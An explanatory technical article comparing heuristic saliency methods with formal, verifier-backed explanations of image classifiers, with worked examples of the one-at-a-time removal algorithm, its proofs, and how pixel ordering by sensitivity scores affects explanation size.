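# Heuristic and Formal Feature Explanations of Image Classifiers

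## Two ways to explain an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the common types of traffic sign. The network reaches its answer through a long chain of arithmetic that does not show a human reader why a picture got its class. Researchers in explainable AI build tools that try to find which parts of the image the decision depended on. Heuristic tools score every part for its influence, which is quick but comes with no guarantee. Formal tools return a set of parts and a mathematical proof that these parts are enough to guarantee the decision, but the proof usually takes far more computing time.

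### Class scores and the margin

An image of a handwritten "2" from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The network therefore receives 784 numbers, each a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each pixel is a feature, the unit that an explanation selects or scores. In colour images, a feature may instead be one colour channel of a pixel. Some methods group similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels and treat each superpixel as a single feature.

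Call the picture $x$ and the network $f$. From $x$ the network computes one score per class (a logit), $f_0(x)$ to $f_9(x)$, and the predicted class $c$ is the one with the highest score. Suppose "2" scores 9.0, "7" scores 6.5 and every other digit scores less. The decision is "2", with 2.5 points to spare. That difference is the margin:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(x)$$

Let $x'$ be an altered version of the picture, with $c$ still the class of the original. The class remains "2" while $m(x')$ is above zero. Once $m(x')$ falls below zero, another digit has a higher score. Many networks convert the scores to percentages in a last step, but this doesn't change which score is largest, so the margin still determines whether the class has changed. The explanation concerns the class the network predicted, whether or not it is correct.

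### Heuristic scores

Heuristic methods measure how the output changes when something in the picture changes. Gradient methods compute how fast the predicted class's score changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Occlusion blanks out a pixel or a patch and records how far the score drops. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the picture, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the features' scores. SHAP also fits a simple local model, and divides the prediction among the features. Anchors looks for a set of superpixels for which the predicted class almost always stays the same when only the rest of the picture changes. The other methods produce a saliency map, which gives every feature a score and which researchers usually display as a heatmap.

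*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) objects that LIME and gradient maps give no guarantee of quality. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) makes a similar objection to LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and gives a medical example of the harm. If a model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar skin lesions but different skin tones, an explanation that names only the lesions is wrong and hides a bias.

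### Formal explanations

Choose a set $E$ of features. Hold the features in $E$ at the values they have in $x$ (these are the fixed features) and let all the others change (the freed features). $E$ is a formal explanation if no allowed change to the freed features alters the class. In the oldest version of the definition every change is allowed:

$$\text{for every } x' \in [0,1]^{784}: \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in E \;\Rightarrow\; m(x') > 0$$

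Ignatiev and colleagues describe a toy classifier that takes two whole numbers and outputs class 2 if both are zero or negative, and class 1 otherwise. The input (3, 2) gets class 1. If the first number stays at 3, the class is 1 whatever the second number is, so the first number alone is a formal explanation. The second number alone is also a formal explanation. The empty set is not, because if both numbers can vary, the input could be (0, 0), which gets class 2.

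Letting freed pixels take any values is a severe test for an explanation of an image, because those values can draw a different digit. Ignatiev and colleagues found that, for networks that separate pairs of digits, the explanations of a "1" did not follow the stroke. A "1" often fits inside the outline of a "3", so some pixels off the stroke had to stay fixed to rule out the "3". The problem can be worse for text, where La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021) warn in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that unbounded changes may leave the entire input as the explanation.

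The remedy is to limit how far each freed feature may move. The limit is the perturbation radius, written $\epsilon$:

$$\text{for every } x': \quad \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in E\big) \text{ and } \big(|x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for } j \notin E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; m(x') > 0$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a freed pixel of brightness 0.40 may take any value from 0.35 to 0.45, independently of its neighbours. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so with $\epsilon = 1$ a freed pixel may take any brightness, as in the unrestricted version.

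An explanation is therefore meaningful only together with its radius. In the toy classifier, if each number can move by at most 2, the first number never drops below 1, so the class cannot change and the explanation is empty. If each can move by 3, both can reach zero or lower, so one of them has to be fixed. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on an MNIST "0". At a radius of 1% they could free every pixel, and the larger they made the radius, the more pixels they had to fix. They treat an empty explanation as a sign that the radius is too small to reveal anything. At the other extreme, if changing any single pixel can alter the class, the explanation is the whole image. The definition does not specify the right radius, and explanations computed at different radii should not be compared by size.

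### Minimal and minimum explanations

Fixing all 784 pixels always gives a formal explanation, but it is useless. People want a set with no superfluous pixels, and there are two standards for that.

A formal explanation $E$ is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. For each feature $j$ in $E$, freeing $j$ along with the features outside $E$ must make a counterexample possible, meaning a permitted change to the image that alters the predicted class. Checking the features one at a time is enough, because fixing additional features never breaks a guarantee. If a smaller subset of $E$ were sufficient, $E$ minus any one of the surplus features would be sufficient too.

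A minimum explanation has the fewest features of all formal explanations for that image and radius. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more features than a minimum one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Fixing the second and third together guarantees the predicted class, but fixing either of them alone does not, so the pair is minimal. Fixing only the first feature also guarantees the class, so the pair is not minimum.

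The VeriX papers, among others, call a minimal explanation "optimal", which can mislead readers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that they mean a local optimum, which is minimal rather than minimum.

Researchers settle for minimal explanations because they take less computation. A minimal explanation takes about one proof attempt per feature, while a minimum one can take exponentially many. Ignatiev and colleagues computed both on a hepatitis dataset with 19 features. The minimal explanations averaged 11.42 features and 0.06 seconds, and the minimum ones averaged 9.39 features and 2.89 seconds. On MNIST digits, a minimal explanation took 52.86 seconds on average, and they found no minimum explanation within an hour. They conclude that minimal explanations are usually only a little larger,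 but they could compare the two only on tabular data with 9 to 22 features, so their experiments don't show how large the gap is on images.

### What a verifier does

Both versions of the definition cover a huge number of pictures (infinitely many, if brightness varies continuously), so trying altered copies can disprove a claim of sufficiency but cannot prove it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses this distinction to separate testing, which runs the network on many cases to look for errors, from verification, which must support its answer with a provable guarantee.

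A verifier is a program that takes a network, a picture, a list of freed features and a radius, and tries to prove that no change to those features within that radius alters the predicted class. A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may instead return "unknown".

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the usual inner workings:

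1. The verifier searches directly for a counterexample. If it finds one, the matter is closed.
2. Otherwise it starts from the allowed range of each pixel and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. At the end it has a lower bound on the margin over all allowed pictures. If the bound is positive, the class is proved safe.
3. If the bound is zero or negative, the verifier splits the problem. In the common ReLU networks a neuron passes its input on when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Treating these as separate cases gives tighter limits in each, and the verifier goes back to step 1 with both.

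Suppose the limits guarantee that "2" scores at least 7.2 on every allowed picture and that no other digit scores more than 6.9. The margin is then always at least 0.3, which proves that the classifier answers "2" on every allowed picture. If the upper limit for the other digits were 7.6, the lower bound on the margin would be −0.4, and the result would be inconclusive. The limits are pessimistic, and there may be no single picture on which "2" gets its lowest score while another digit gets its highest.

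Each split can double the number of cases. No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes this hardness but also points to rapid recent progress in verifiers. In practice, verifiers stop at a time limit and return "unknown". It is then safe to keep the feature being tested fixed, since the explanation remains sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

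### Why a proof is not a score

The toy classifier with two numbers also shows why sufficiency and influence can differ. Changing either number alone, by any amount, leaves the class at 1. A method that changes one feature at a time and checks the class would therefore give both numbers a score of zero, even though letting both vary together can change the decision. Boumazouza and colleagues make the general point that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

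A pixel can also rank highest in a heatmap without being able to change the decision by itself. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and the worst allowed change to that pixel reduces the margin by 1.0, changing only that pixel leaves the decision the same. No cut-off on a saliency map guarantees that the pixels above it are enough to determine the decision.

Wu and colleagues tested how often Anchors explanations, which carry no guarantee, fail in practice. They took 100 Anchors explanations of MNIST digits and 100 of traffic signs from GTSRB, a German road-sign dataset, and overlaid each explanation on other images from the same dataset. After 10 such changes, 85 of the digit explanations and 72 of the sign explanations had kept their class every time. After 1,000 changes, only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the sign explanations had. The classifier labeled one "keep right" sign with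 a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. They left LIME out of the test because this kind of robustness is not a primary goal of LIME, which is fair. Replacing the background also changes an image much more than their own method, VeriX, is designed to handle. Its proofs in that comparison covered changes of 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for signs. The experiment therefore shows that Anchors explanations are often not sufficient under large changes, but not that VeriX explanations would be sufficient under the same changes.

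A formal explanation can also leave out relevant information. For the input (3, 2), the set containing only the first number is a correct, minimal explanation, but it doesn't show that the second number alone would work equally well.

### From logic to pictures

The idea comes from logic, where a set of feature values is an implicant of a decision if it implies the decision, and a prime implicant if no proper subset of it does (*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, 2021). Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied this to classifiers built from probability tables in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). In their school-admission example, a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average together suffice for rejection, whatever else is in the application. They called such a set a prime-implicant explanation. Later authors also use "abductive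 explanation" or "sufficient reason" for what is essentially a minimal formal explanation with unrestricted changes.

Their approach first compiles the classifier into another representation, whose size can grow exponentially in the worst case, and the compilation works only for that type of classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues instead wrote the classifier as a system of constraints and used a general-purpose solver to check sufficiency, so their method works for any model that can be written this way. On images, it handled networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two digits apart. The explanations were large, containing on average 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500 of 784.

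La Malfa and colleagues introduced bounded changes. They worked on text, with words as features, and mostly let a word change only into one of its closest neighbours in meaning. Wu and colleagues applied the idea to images with VeriX, which lets each freed pixel vary continuously within $\epsilon$. They ran it on digits, traffic signs and camera pictures from a taxiing aircraft. Their MNIST explanations averaged 180.6 pixels at a radius of 5%. That is far fewer than 500, but the networks and the range of change that the proof has to cover both differ, so the figures do not measure an improvement in method.

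### Feature order and missed features

All these minimal explanations are found by testing features for removal one at a time, and the order affects the result. When Ignatiev and colleagues started at the top left corner of the image, the explanations were concentrated in the bottom part. When they started with the pixels farthest from the centre, they got different explanations for the same digits, with equally strong guarantees. A good order would presumably test the unimportant pixels first, but as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, identifying those pixels requires the very information that the explanation is supposed to provide. Heuristic scores can estimate that information with little computation. One of the two questions in the following sections is how much the feature order changes the content and size of a formal explanation, and which scores produce a good order.

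The other starts from the handwritten "2". When the picture is split into segments, as in Anchors, the natural choice is the stroke of the digit. The explanation from VeriX contained pixels of the stroke and also scattered black pixels from the background. Wu and colleagues suggest that these background pixels matter because the digit could be a "0" or a "3" if pixels on the left and in the middle were white. A single picture, picked as an illustration, cannot show that this happens often. A test across many images is needed to find out whether heuristic maps regularly miss features that formal methods find, and whether those features matter to the decision.

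## Computing a formal explanation by freeing features one at a time

The loop that produces a minimal explanation takes only a few lines of code. Its result depends on what counts as a feature and how much a freed feature may change, both of which must be chosen before the loop runs.

### Pixels, colour channels or superpixels

In a greyscale image of a digit, the obvious feature is the pixel, but in a colour image a feature can be either a whole pixel or one of its channel values. The traffic sign images that Wu and colleagues used measure 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 1,024 pixels or 3,072 channel values. Freeing a pixel lets all three of its values change at once, whereas treating each channel value as a feature allows an explanation to fix a pixel's red value and free its green and blue. This is more precise, but it triples the number of features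 to test. Wu and colleagues give their explanation sizes in pixels.

A coarse explanation always converts into a finer one. If fixing 100 pixels is sufficient, fixing their 300 channel values is sufficient too, because these are the same numbers. But the finer explanation may not be minimal, since one of the 300 values can be superfluous even if no whole pixel is.

The same goes for superpixels, which some researchers prefer because they are easier to look at. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) warns that explanations built from single pixels can be highly fragmented, and groups pixels into superpixels to get coherent regions. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) defines an explanation as a minimal set of superpixels that keeps at least 90% of the original class score when everything else is blurred. *Explanations for Occluded Images*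 (2021) describes a search that starts with a few large superpixels and splits only those with a high share of responsibility for the class. This search can miss an important pixel whose neighbours hardly matter, although the paper reports that this does not happen in practice.

None of these methods uses a verifier. Blurring the rest of the picture, or painting it in the background colour, tests only one altered picture, so it proves nothing about other alterations. Superpixels can also serve as the features in a formal explanation. Freeing a superpixel lets every pixel in it vary independently within the radius. With 50 superpixels, a digit needs 50 proof attempts instead of one for each of its 784 pixels.

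A drawback of using superpixels is that the explanation depends on their boundaries. If one pixel in a superpixel has to stay fixed, the whole superpixel stays fixed. Wu and colleagues show an example of this problem with Anchors, using a "keep right" sign photographed against strong light. The light distorted the segmentation, so the explanation included an area outside the sign.

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) use neurons instead of pixels as features. They take the neurons in the layer just before the class scores, which they call concepts, and prove that a minimal set of them guarantees the class. To display this set as a picture, they trace its neurons back to the pixels with Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, two heuristic scoring methods. The proof therefore covers the neurons and not the highlighted pixels. It also requires known upper and lower limits on the neuron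 values, which the common ReLU networks don't have. For those networks, they suggest estimating the limits from sample pictures, which weakens the proof to a statistical guarantee.

### The size of the radius

A smaller radius allows fewer altered pictures, so any set of pixels that is sufficient at a radius of 10% is also sufficient at 5%. The minimum explanation therefore can never grow when the radius shrinks.

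Wu and colleagues showed the effect on an MNIST "0". They lowered the radius in steps from 100% to 10%, then to 5%, and gave a new colour to the pixels they could free at each step. Some pixels were free at 100%, others only at smaller radii, and the rest had to stay fixed even at 5%. The shape of the "0" is recognisable in the resulting map. At 1%, as described earlier, the explanation was empty.

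A made-up example shows why very small and very large radii both give uninformative explanations. Suppose the margin is 2.5, as for the handwritten "2", and each of the 784 pixels can lower it by 0.2 per unit change in its brightness. At a radius of 1%, all the pixels together can lower the margin by 784 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 1.57. The class cannot change even with every pixel free, so the explanation is empty. At 5%, each pixel can lower the margin by 0.01, so 249 pixels can be free and 535 have to stay fixed. At 100%, each pixel can lower it by 0.2, so only 12 can be free. The explanation consists of the other 772, which is almost the whole picture.

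In real networks, pixels differ in influence, and the useful range of radii varies from one network to the next. In their follow-up system VeriX+, Wu and colleagues used a radius of 5% to compare an ordinary MNIST network with one trained on deliberately manipulated digits to make it more robust. For 4% of the digits the ordinary network classified correctly, no change within that radius altered the prediction, so the explanation was empty. In the robust network, the figure was 52.3%. Wu and colleagues leave such digits out when they average explanation sizes. This is reasonable, but it means that the robust network's average (128.22 pixels, against 177.20 for the ordinary one) covers only the less stable digits.

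Published radii vary accordingly. VeriX+ uses 5% for MNIST and 1% for both traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban work with networks trained to withstand larger changes, and show examples with 25% for MNIST and 16/255 (about 6%) for CIFAR-10.

Brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so Wu and colleagues cut off the allowed interval at those limits. With a radius of 5%, a black background pixel can get brighter by up to 0.05 but cannot get darker. The definition in VeriX also permits a limit on the combined change of all freed pixels instead of a separate limit for each. The algorithm is the same with either kind of limit.

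### The removal algorithm

The algorithm takes the network, the picture $x$ with its predicted class $c$, the radius $\epsilon$ and a feature order.

```
freed = {}
fixed = {}
for each feature i, in the chosen order:
    ask the verifier: if the features in freed and feature i
        may each move by up to epsilon, and all other features
        keep their values in x, is the class always c?
    if the verifier proves it:
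        add i to freed
    otherwise:
        add i to fixed
return fixed
```

Ignatiev et al. and Wu et al. both use this loop. Wu et al. took it from a 1991 method for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs, which removes one constraint at a time and checks whether the contradiction remains. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the same one-at-a-time test.

Wu and colleagues give an example run on an input with nine features, tested in the order 1 to 9. The verifier first proves that the predicted class cannot change when only feature 1 varies, so feature 1 becomes free. It then proves the same with features 1 and 2 free, and again with 1, 2 and 3. Freeing feature 4 as well produces a counterexample, so feature 4 stays fixed. Freeing feature 5 along with 1, 2 and 3 also produces a counterexample, so feature 5 stays fixed too. Features 6, 7 and 9 can be freed, but feature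 8 cannot. The explanation is the set of fixed features, {4, 5, 8}.

The counterexample for feature 4 may also change features 1, 2 and 3. Changing feature 4 alone might not change the class, but the loop fixes it because changing it together with the features that are already free can. The result therefore depends on the order in which the loop tries the features. The loop also produces a counterexample for each fixed feature, an image that the network puts in another class, without extra computation.

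### Proof that the result is sufficient and minimal

A set of features is safe if no allowed change to those features alters the class. A set $E$ is a formal explanation exactly when the features outside $E$ form a safe set.

The proofs rely on the fact that every subset of a safe set is safe. A freed feature may keep its original value, so freeing more features still allows every altered picture that was possible before.

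The freed set starts empty, which is safe because the only allowed picture is $x$ itself. The loop adds a feature only after the verifier has proved that the enlarged set is safe, so the freed set is safe after every step. The features still fixed at the end are therefore sufficient, which makes them a formal explanation. This argument requires only that the verifier never claims a false proof. It also means that a user can stop the loop early and count all untested features as fixed. The resulting explanation may be larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient.

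The finished explanation is minimal because dropping any feature $j$ from it would break the guarantee. When the loop reached $j$, the verifier found a counterexample that changes only $j$ and features in $F_j$, the set already free at that point. Freed features stay free, so the final freed set $F$ contains $F_j$. The same counterexample is therefore still allowed when $j$ and the features in $F$ are free.

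This second proof needs a complete verifier, because an answer of "unknown" comes without a counterexample. The proof also shows that one pass is enough, because a feature that fails its test will fail again later, when more features are free.

The loop calls the verifier once per feature. With pixels as features, that makes 784 calls for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a traffic sign. To prove that a "2" stays a "2", the verifier has to rule out the nine other digits, and Wu and colleagues point out that in the worst case this takes nine separate checks per call. One MNIST image could therefore require 7,056 checks. Testing several features in one call can reduce this number.

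### Some order finds every minimal explanation

Let $E$ be any minimal explanation, and suppose the loop tests all the features outside $E$ first, in any order, and then the features in $E$. The features outside $E$ together form a safe set, so every subset of them is also safe, and a complete verifier proves this for each subset the loop tests. The loop therefore frees every feature outside $E$. Because $E$ is minimal, freeing any of its features as well would make a counterexample possible, so the loop fixes all of them and returns exactly $E$.

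Ignatiev and colleagues note that, for the toy classifier with the input (3, 2), the explanation depends on the order in which the loop tests the numbers. Either number alone guarantees class 1, so if the loop tests the first number first, it frees that number and returns the second. In the opposite order, it returns the first.

This includes the minimum explanations, so some order always leads to the smallest explanation. The proof doesn't help find that order, because it builds the order from an explanation that is already known. Trying all orders is infeasible even for small inputs.

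A single decision can have a very large number of minimal explanations. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, counted them for 94,174 decisions on 37 tabular datasets. Some decisions had only one, but the average was 29,207.5, which is an underestimate because they stopped counting at a million per decision. The work described so far has no comparable counts for images, but *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* reports that a search often finds several minimal sets of superpixels for one image, although that search relies on blurring rather than proof.

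### Example one: costs that add up

Suppose the margin is 1 and there are four features. Freeing $a$ can lower the margin by at most 0.9, $b$ by 0.7, $c$ by 0.5 and $d$ by 0.4. Suppose also that these maximum drops add up when several features are free. A set of features is then safe to free if its maximum drops total less than 1.

The table shows two runs of the loop. Each cell gives the total cost of the features that are free in that test.

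| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Fourth test | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least influential first | d: 0.4, freed | c: 0.9, freed | b: 1.6, fixed | a: 1.8, fixed | {a, b} |
| Most influential first | a: 0.9, freed | b: 1.6, fixed | c: 1.4, fixed | d: 1.3, fixed | {b, c, d} |

The loop tests features for removal, so the feature it tests first has the best chance of being removed. Here it starts with the most influential feature, $a$. The margin is large enough to free $a$ alone, but not to free any other feature as well. The resulting explanation, {b, c, d}, is correct and minimal, yet it omits the most influential feature. A reader who took it for a list of everything that mattered would wrongly conclude that $a$ was irrelevant.

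Freeing $b$ first always gives a third minimal explanation, {a, c, d}. No feature is in all three explanations. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 lead to {a, b} and 6 to each of the larger explanations.

Costs add up exactly in a linear classifier, where the margin over the rival class is a weighted sum of the feature values. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, then moving it by at most $\epsilon$ costs at most

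$$\delta_i = |w_i|\,\epsilon$$

and somewhat less if the limits of the brightness range cut the movement short.

With such costs and a single rival class, ascending order always finds a minimum explanation. Let the features be numbered so that $\delta_1 \le \delta_2 \le \dots \le \delta_d$, and suppose the loop frees the first $k$ features before feature $k+1$ would bring the total to $m(x)$ or more. The remaining features cost at least as much as feature $k+1$, so none of them can be freed either, and the explanation has $d-k$ features. A smaller explanation would have to free at least $k+1$ features, which is impossible because even the $k+1$ cheapest have a total cost of at least $m(x)$.

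Marques-Silva and colleagues prove the same result by choosing which features to keep fixed. If a minimum explanation lacks the feature that can reduce the margin most when freed, that feature can replace one of the others. The size stays the same, and freeing the remaining features can reduce the margin no further than before, so the explanation is still sufficient. Repeating the swap with the feature that can reduce the margin second most, and so on, produces the explanation made up of the features with the largest possible reductions. For linear classifiers, a sorted list of these reductions is therefore enough to find a minimum explanation without a verifier. Their program computed each explanation in at most a few tens of microseconds.

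Their worked example is a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from whether they like each of four radio stations. It treats the features as independent evidence, which adds up after taking logarithms. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56. Freeing stations 1 to 4 can reduce the margin by up to 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively. If we free the stations in ascending order of reduction, station 3 leaves the margin unchanged and station 4 brings the total reduction to 2.49, just under the margin. Stations 1 and 2 have to stay fixed. The order makes no difference here, because freeing either of those two alone could reduce the margin by more than 2.56.

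The classifier uses station 3 even though its cost is zero. A feature's cost measures how much changing it can weaken the prediction. Liking station 3 is evidence for an older listener, so changing that answer could only strengthen the prediction of "young". Any feature that already counts against the predicted class as strongly as it can has a cost of zero.

### Several rival classes

An image classifier usually has more than two classes, and ascending order then loses its guarantee even if the costs against each rival add up. Suppose the classifier answers "2" with a margin of 1 over "7" and also a margin of 1 over "3". There are three features:

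| Feature | Cost against "7" | Cost against "3" |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q | 0.6 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0.6 |

Freeing $p$ alone leaves the "2" ahead by 0.5, while freeing $q$ or $r$ alone leaves it ahead by only 0.4. By this measure $p$ is the least influential feature, so the procedure frees it first. Freeing $q$ as well would then reduce the lead over "7" by a total of 1.1, which is more than the original lead. Freeing $r$ would do the same to the lead over "3", so both $q$ and $r$ stay fixed. But fixing $p$ alone would have been enough, because $q$ and $r$ reduce the lead over different classes and can be free together.

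Hoarau and colleagues face this problem with neurons. Because the last layer of a network is linear, the amounts by which freeing each neuron can reduce the predicted class's lead over a given rival do add up. But a neuron that can reduce the lead over one rival only slightly may reduce the lead over another by a lot. They conclude that with several rivals "no single static ordering is available". Some order does lead to the minimum, by the proof above, but there is no simple way to find it by sorting. The exact minimum is the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem that they consider impractical for large numbers of features.

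They propose two shortcuts instead. LowGain frees the feature with the smallest total cost over all rivals. At each step, MaxMin frees the feature that, given the current state, leaves the narrowest margin as wide as possible. In the table above, LowGain starts with $q$ and $r$ and finds the minimum explanation, while MaxMin starts with $p$ and does not. MaxMin can also find a smaller explanation than LowGain. If $p$ costs 0.8 against "7" and nothing against "3", and $q$ and $r$ each cost 0.4 against "7" and 0.45 against "3", LowGain starts with $p$ and returns two features, while MaxMin frees $q$ and $r$ and returns only $p$.

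### Example two: features that interact

In a network with several layers, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the effects of freeing individual features cannot simply be added together, even against a single rival class.

Suppose again that the margin is 1. Changing $u$ alone does not reduce it, and changing $v_1$, $v_2$ or $v_3$ reduces it by 0.1 each. But if $u$ changes together with at least one of the others, the margin drops by 1 more. An ordinary ReLU network can behave like this. Let $s$ be the distance that $u$ has moved, as a share of the maximum, and $t$ the largest such share among the other three. The extra drop is then the smaller of $s$ and $t$, which equals $s - \max(0, s - t)$, and ReLU neurons can compute that exactly.

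In ascending order, the procedure first frees $u$, which has a cost of 0. Freeing $v_1$ as well would raise the cost to 1.1, so $v_1$ stays fixed, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ stay fixed for the same reason. The explanation is therefore {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$}. But fixing $u$ alone would have been enough, because freeing the other three together has a cost of only 0.3.

The gap can be nearly as large as the image. With one pixel of type $u$ and 783 others that use up 0.001 each when freed, ascending order returns 783 pixels, while the minimum explanation has one.

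Interaction between features can also reverse the usual effect of the radius, so that a larger radius gives a smaller explanation. Suppose that at a larger radius, freeing $u$ alone can change the prediction, and that $u$ has a cost of 1 while the other three features have a cost of 0.2 each. In ascending order, the loop now frees those three first, at a total cost of 0.6, and returns {$u$}. This is consistent with the earlier point about minimum explanations, because {$u$} was also sufficient at the smaller radius, although the loop didn't find it there.

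Descending order would have solved example two, but no rule that orders features by their single-feature scores can work every time. Suppose there are four features, each of which lowers the output by 0.1 when it changes alone, and four networks, each with a different feature in the role of $u$. Changing that feature together with any other lowers the output by 1 more. When only one feature changes at a time, all four networks give exactly the same outputs, so any score that depends only on those outputs leads to the same order for all four. The first feature in that order has the role of $u$ in one of the networks. In that network, the loop frees it, has to fix the other three, and returns three features when one would be enough.

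So no score computed from changes to one feature at a time, such as single-pixel occlusion, can guarantee the smallest explanation. Recomputing the scores after every step, as MaxMin does, makes no difference here because the first choice already decides the outcome. Only measurements of real orders can show how often real networks resemble example two.

This argument does not apply to scores based on changing many features together, but there is a more general reason to doubt that such scores could always produce the best order. If a quickly computed score always did, the loop would find the smallest explanation with one verifier call per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding the smallest explanation is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the ones a verifier solves. Most experts do not expect problems this hard to be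 solvable with so few verifier calls.

Guaranteeing the smallest explanation requires a different search, which Ignatiev and colleagues also describe. Every explanation must include at least one of the features that a counterexample changes, since otherwise the counterexample would still be possible. The search collects these groups of changed features. At each step, it passes the verifier the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every group. If the verifier finds a new counterexample, the search adds another group. If the verifier proves the set sufficient, the set is a minimum explanation, because every explanation must contain a feature from each group and no smaller set does.

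In example two, the search first proposes the empty set. If the verifier returns a counterexample that changes $u$ and $v_1$, the search might next propose {$v_1$}, and the verifier might return a counterexample that changes $u$ and $v_2$. Only $u$ changes in both counterexamples, so the search then proposes {$u$}, which the verifier proves sufficient. This takes three verifier calls, one fewer than the removal loop needs for four features. On MNIST digits, which have hundreds of pixels, this search did not finish within an hour.

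## Ordering pixels by how sensitive the network is to them

A sensitivity order ranks pixels by an estimate of how much each one alone can affect the decision, and the removal loop frees the pixels with the least estimated effect first. As example two showed, no such estimate can guarantee the smallest explanation. On real networks, the results differ a lot between handwritten digits and colour images.

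A tiny calculation is enough to compare the estimates. Take one pixel with brightness $z = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.1, and hold all other pixels at their values, so that they contribute only constants. Two hidden neurons respond to the pixel, and two classes compete:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(4z - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(4z - 2.2)$$

$$f_{\text{two}} = 2 + h_1 - 2h_2, \qquad f_{\text{seven}} = 1 + h_1$$

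At $z = 0.5$ the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so "2" scores 3, "7" scores 2 and the margin is 1. The first neuron raises both scores equally, so the margin is always $1 - 2h_2$. It is lowest at the bright end of the allowed range, $z = 0.6$, where $h_2 = 0.2$ and the margin is 0.6. Freeing this pixel therefore actually lowers the worst-case margin by 0.4.

### The gradient

The gradient of the margin gives the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel gets brighter. If that rate held over the whole allowed range, freeing pixel $i$ would cost

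$$\hat\delta_i = \epsilon \left| \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For a linear classifier with one rival class, this score equals $\delta_i$ from example one. It also takes the least computation of the scores, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

This ordering is weak because a gradient describes the network at only one point. In the small network, the second neuron is off at $z = 0.5$, so the gradient of the margin and the predicted drop in the margin are both zero, although the true drop is 0.4. The gradient also covers only the rival that is strongest on the unaltered picture. Since $\epsilon$ multiplies every score equally, the order is the same at every radius, even though the pixel in the example is harmless at a radius of 0.05, where the second neuron never switches on, but not at 0.1.

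The absolute value in the formula assumes that the pixel can get either brighter or darker. A black pixel can only get brighter, so changing it can reduce the margin only if the gradient is negative. For a white pixel, which can only get darker, the gradient must be positive. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, an order that ignores this will treat many pixels as if changing them could reduce the margin when it can't.

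### Deletion and reversal

VeriX changes one pixel, runs the network again and records how much the score of the predicted class drops. Wu and colleagues define the sensitivity of pixel $i$ as

$$s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

where $x'$ is the picture with $x_i$ replaced either by 0 (deletion) or by $1 - x_i$ (reversal). The loop tests pixels from the lowest score to the highest. An MNIST digit needs 784 extra runs of the network, which is little next to 784 verifier calls.

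Deleting a black pixel replaces 0 with 0, so its sensitivity score is zero regardless of how the network uses it. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so they all tie, and the loop tests them in an arbitrary order before any pixel whose deletion lowers the class score. But the guarantee has to hold when those pixels get brighter, which deletion doesn't test. Wu and colleagues therefore used reversal for MNIST, and kept deletion for traffic signs.

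Reversal also fails to detect sensitivity to pixels of medium brightness. The pixel in the small network has brightness 0.5, so reversing it changes nothing and the score is zero. Deleting it lowers the output for "2" from 3 to 2, which gives a score of 1, but the output for "7" falls by the same amount, so the margin between them doesn't change.

Sensitivity is also signed, so lowest-first order puts negative values before zero. Suppose two pixels both have brightness 0.4. Brightening the first lowers the score of "2" at a rate of 2 per unit, and brightening the second raises it at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Deleting the first pixel raises the score by 0.8, and deleting the second lowers it by 0.2, so their sensitivities are −0.8 and 0.2. The loop therefore frees the first pixel first. But with a radius of 0.05, both pixels can get brighter or darker. The pixel ranked as safer to free can then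 lower the score by 0.1 (by getting brighter), four times as much as the 0.025 possible with the other (by getting darker).

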